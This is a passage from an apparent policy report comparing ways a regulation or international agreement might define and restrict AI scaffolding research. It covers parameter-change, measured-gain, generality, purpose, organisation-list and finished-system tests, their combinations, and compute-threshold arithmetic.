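| Database connector | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Compaction method | Exempt | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Exempt | Unclear |
| Jointly trained retriever | Restricted | Unclear | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Scaffold that supplies training records | Code exempt, training restricted | Exempt | Restricted | Exempt | Restricted | Unclear |
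| Experiment orchestrator | Code exempt, experiments restricted | Unclear | Exempt | Restricted | Exempt | Restricted |

The tests give the same result only for the connector. Their results differ most for the compaction method, which is the purest case of scaffolding research because its developers set out to make agents better in general and succeeded without changing any parameters. Its result under the finished-system test depends on which model someone runs it with, and the university group doesn't control that choice.

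### Parameter change

This test has the clearest boundary. An inspector can compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's parameters before and after the work, and any change to the parameters will almost certainly change the fingerprint. To find out whether a developer trained some other model, the inspector also needs training code and records of what the chips were doing.

The test misses anything a scaffold achieves with a fixed model, including an agent that rewrites its own tools. It also wrongly includes the hospital, whose small model poses no threat. And it separates techniques that look similar. In test-time training, a system adjusts its parameters while it works on a user's problem. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that asking whether the parameters are frozen would catch this but miss a scaffold that expands itself, although a user may notice only that both systems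 improved during the task.

A drafter has to decide which model the test covers for the scaffold that supplies training records and for the orchestrator. Neither project changes the model inside its scaffold, but the company and the start-up each train another model. A rule that refers to "the model" could exempt both projects entirely. A rule that refers to "any model" covers the training and the experiments but still leaves the scaffold code legal.

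### Measured gain

A rule based on measured gain would apply to the compaction method whatever its developers called it. But somebody has to do the measuring, with agreed models, benchmarks and baselines. If a model solves about half the tasks, the difference between its scores in two separate runs of $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 100 tasks per run, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about seven points, so a five-point gain could easily be luck. For five points to equal two standard errors, each run needs 800 tasks. Testing both scaffolds on the same tasks reduces that number somewhat, but no software team will run that many tasks to fix a retry loop.

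A careful team can still get the scoring wrong. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own scorer for SWE-bench Lite, and when they first tested it on fixes known to be correct, it rejected them on 23 of 50 tasks. After they repaired the scorer, the stronger model solved 85–89% of tasks if a fix had to pass only 60% of the tests, and 71–75% if it had to pass all of them. For the weaker model, the scoring rule also changed which kind of feedback produced higher scores. A developer near a legal threshold would have an incentive to argue for the more favourable rule.

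The verdict also depends on the baseline and the test conditions. A retriever trained jointly with its model may look much better than keyword search but only slightly better than a version whose search component is frozen, as in the original RAG experiments. The retry fix improves results a lot if the connection keeps dropping during the test, but not at all if the connection is perfect.

The test also misses gradual progress, since a laboratory could make five separate changes worth two points each. A limit on the total improvement since a fixed date would fix this. But whether a developer crossed the limit would then depend on what everyone else had already contributed, and the one who crossed it might have made the smallest change.

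### Generality

Benson-Tilsen's copying rule is meant to separate tools for a particular job from progress towards general AI. It works well for the connector and the hospital's retriever, since neither would be much use to a tax office. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues exempts specific applications with a similar aim.

The rule is awkward for software, though, because programmers try to write code that works anywhere. The retry fix fails the test because it does this well. A connector for one shop's stock records would pass, but not one that handles every common type of database. Taken literally, the rule would discourage shared libraries and reward people for writing the same code many times.

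It also exempts the orchestrator, which works only in AI research, even though the resulting models could be useful in every field. A drafter could fix this by excluding AI research from the exemption. Benson-Tilsen's rule against searches over rich spaces of algorithms would probably catch the orchestrator too, because it looks for better training programs. The same rule might catch an ordinary compiler that tries many ways to speed up a program.

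An inspector would need to move the system into several other fields and decide whether it "works well" there, which brings back the problems of measuring a gain. Removing the system's knowledge of its field would be even harder, because in a scaffold most of that knowledge may be in the model, where nobody can easily take it out. It's also unclear whether the rule should apply to a trained system or to the method used to train it. The hospital's retriever won't transfer to tax law, but anyone with tax documents could train one the same way.

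### Purpose and people

Asking developers what they are trying to do takes little effort, and most will probably answer honestly. A purpose test covers the university group and the start-up, since both announced their aims. It misses the AI company, which can truthfully call its scaffold a product. After a few prosecutions, the start-up would presumably avoid the test too, by describing its orchestrator as office automation.

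To check a declaration, inspectors would need research plans, internal messages and people willing to talk. Scher notes that requiring high-risk researchers to register their plans would at least reduce plausible deniability. If restricted work took place anyway, either the authorities had misclassified it or someone had evaded the process. With scaffolding, it is also possible that a change worked much better than its developers expected.

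The purpose test would also wrongly cover safety evaluators such as Barnes, who openly try to get as much as possible out of a model, unless the drafters exempted them.

A list of organisations is easier to administer. It addresses the worry that a laboratory under a training freeze will move its research staff to scaffolding. It also exempts the shop, the hospital and nearly everyone else who writes this code. The evidence is company registers, employment records and signed statements. Scher suggests statements from at least five employees in different divisions, but expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

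The list would miss a lot of important work, because talented outsiders can build scaffolds without training a model, as happened with SWE-agent and AutoGPT. A laboratory could also wait for outsiders to publish a compaction method and then use it. The list would also restrict a change to a listed company's login screen, unless the drafters combined the list with another test.

Ansari treats people who fine-tune models or build scaffolds as a separate role from the developer, the company that runs the model and the end user. This category fits the orchestrator, whose builder is neither a frontier laboratory nor an ordinary customer. But it also groups fine-tuners, who change a model's parameters, with scaffold builders, who don't. Williams and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers before governments regulate these downstream developers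 directly.

### The finished system

A test based on what the finished agent can do best fits the purpose of having a rule. It exempts the connector, the hospital and the retry fix, and covers the orchestrator however its founders describe it. But the evidence it requires is the hardest to gather, because inspectors have to test the agent for dangerous abilities, and if they find none, they may not have tried hard enough.

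They also have to know when to test again. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the companies' own safety frameworks mostly tie new assessments to training. Google DeepMind's framework calls for one after a post-training run, and Anthropic's calls for one after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covered any agentic system that substantially raised the frontier of capability, but OpenAI decided what was substantial. If a start-up releases a better scaffold the day after an assessment, a schedule based on training won't trigger a new one.

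Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could help regulators choose a better trigger for reassessment. The experimenter would give one fixed model four increasingly capable scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. For each scaffold, the experimenter would record the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If the share stays flat, the better scaffolds only help the agent solve the same tasks sooner. If it rises, they make new tasks possible, and a regulator would have good grounds to require a fresh assessment whenever a developer made that kind of change.

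High scores can also be misleading. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* distinguishes an agent that discovers a method from one that carries out a method its scaffold spells out. An orchestrator with a detailed script might run excellent experiments of a kind people had already designed. The paper recommends testing agents at several levels, from an open instruction to a scripted pipeline, which would show how much of the research the agent does itself.

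This test can assign responsibility unfairly. Suppose the law bans any agent that can complete half of a set of AI research tasks, and an agent completes 49%. Someone then fixes its retry loop, which raises the figure to 51%. That person has created the illegal system, despite contributing the least to it. It might be fairer to place the duty on whoever runs the model and scaffold together, but if the model is open-weight and the scaffold is published, that could be anybody.

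### Combining the tests

Because the tests fail in different cases, a drafter could combine them. One option is to exempt all scaffold code and regulate its use in training. Anyone could write, publish and sell a scaffold, but a developer who trained a model inside it or on the records it produced would have to follow the rules on training. The shop, the software firm and the university group could carry on as before. The AI company could sell its coding agent but would have to follow those rules if it trained a model on what the agent did.

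Inspectors wouldn't have to classify any code under this rule, but they would have to know where training data came from. Scher suggests that an agreement could restrict the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may produce it or the subjects it covers. These limits would cover agents' records without requiring a definition of a scaffold. They would also change current practice considerably, since agents' runs make up about three quarters of Poolside's fine-tuning data. Methods for proving which data went into a model need more research before inspectors can rely on them.

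The hospital would still need an exemption, and a minimum size seems the obvious one. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 400 million parameters trained on a billion tokens needs about

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^8) \times 10^9 = 2.4 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about a four-thousandth of the $10^{22}$ FLOP threshold at which the November 2025 agreement would require approval. But developers often need less than $10^{22}$ FLOP to find a better training method, so a floor at that level would also exempt many of the orchestrator's experiments, unless a separate rule covered new training methods at any size.

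This combination deliberately does not cover improvements such as the compaction method. A drafter who thinks that too risky could add the finished-system test as a backstop. Scaffold research would stay legal, but if an assessment found that a model and scaffold together had a listed ability, the authorities could restrict access to the model. Model providers could enforce the restriction for models on their own servers, but nobody could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

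A rule could also combine the list of organisations with measured gain. Only the high-risk companies on the list would have to report large improvements to their scaffolds, and they already have the staff and benchmarks to measure them. The rule would show whether a laboratory had moved its training researchers to scaffolding, with little burden on anyone else. It wouldn't prevent such a move, and it would miss progress elsewhere until a company on the list adopted it.

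*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests two compute thresholds: a high one for all models and a much lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models that developers have trained to benefit from large amounts of inference compute. The lower threshold would cover some of the models that gain most from long agent runs, and inspectors could apply it without reading scaffold code. But it identifies these models by their post-training, so a model that an outsider improved with a scaffold alone would still be subject only to the higher threshold.
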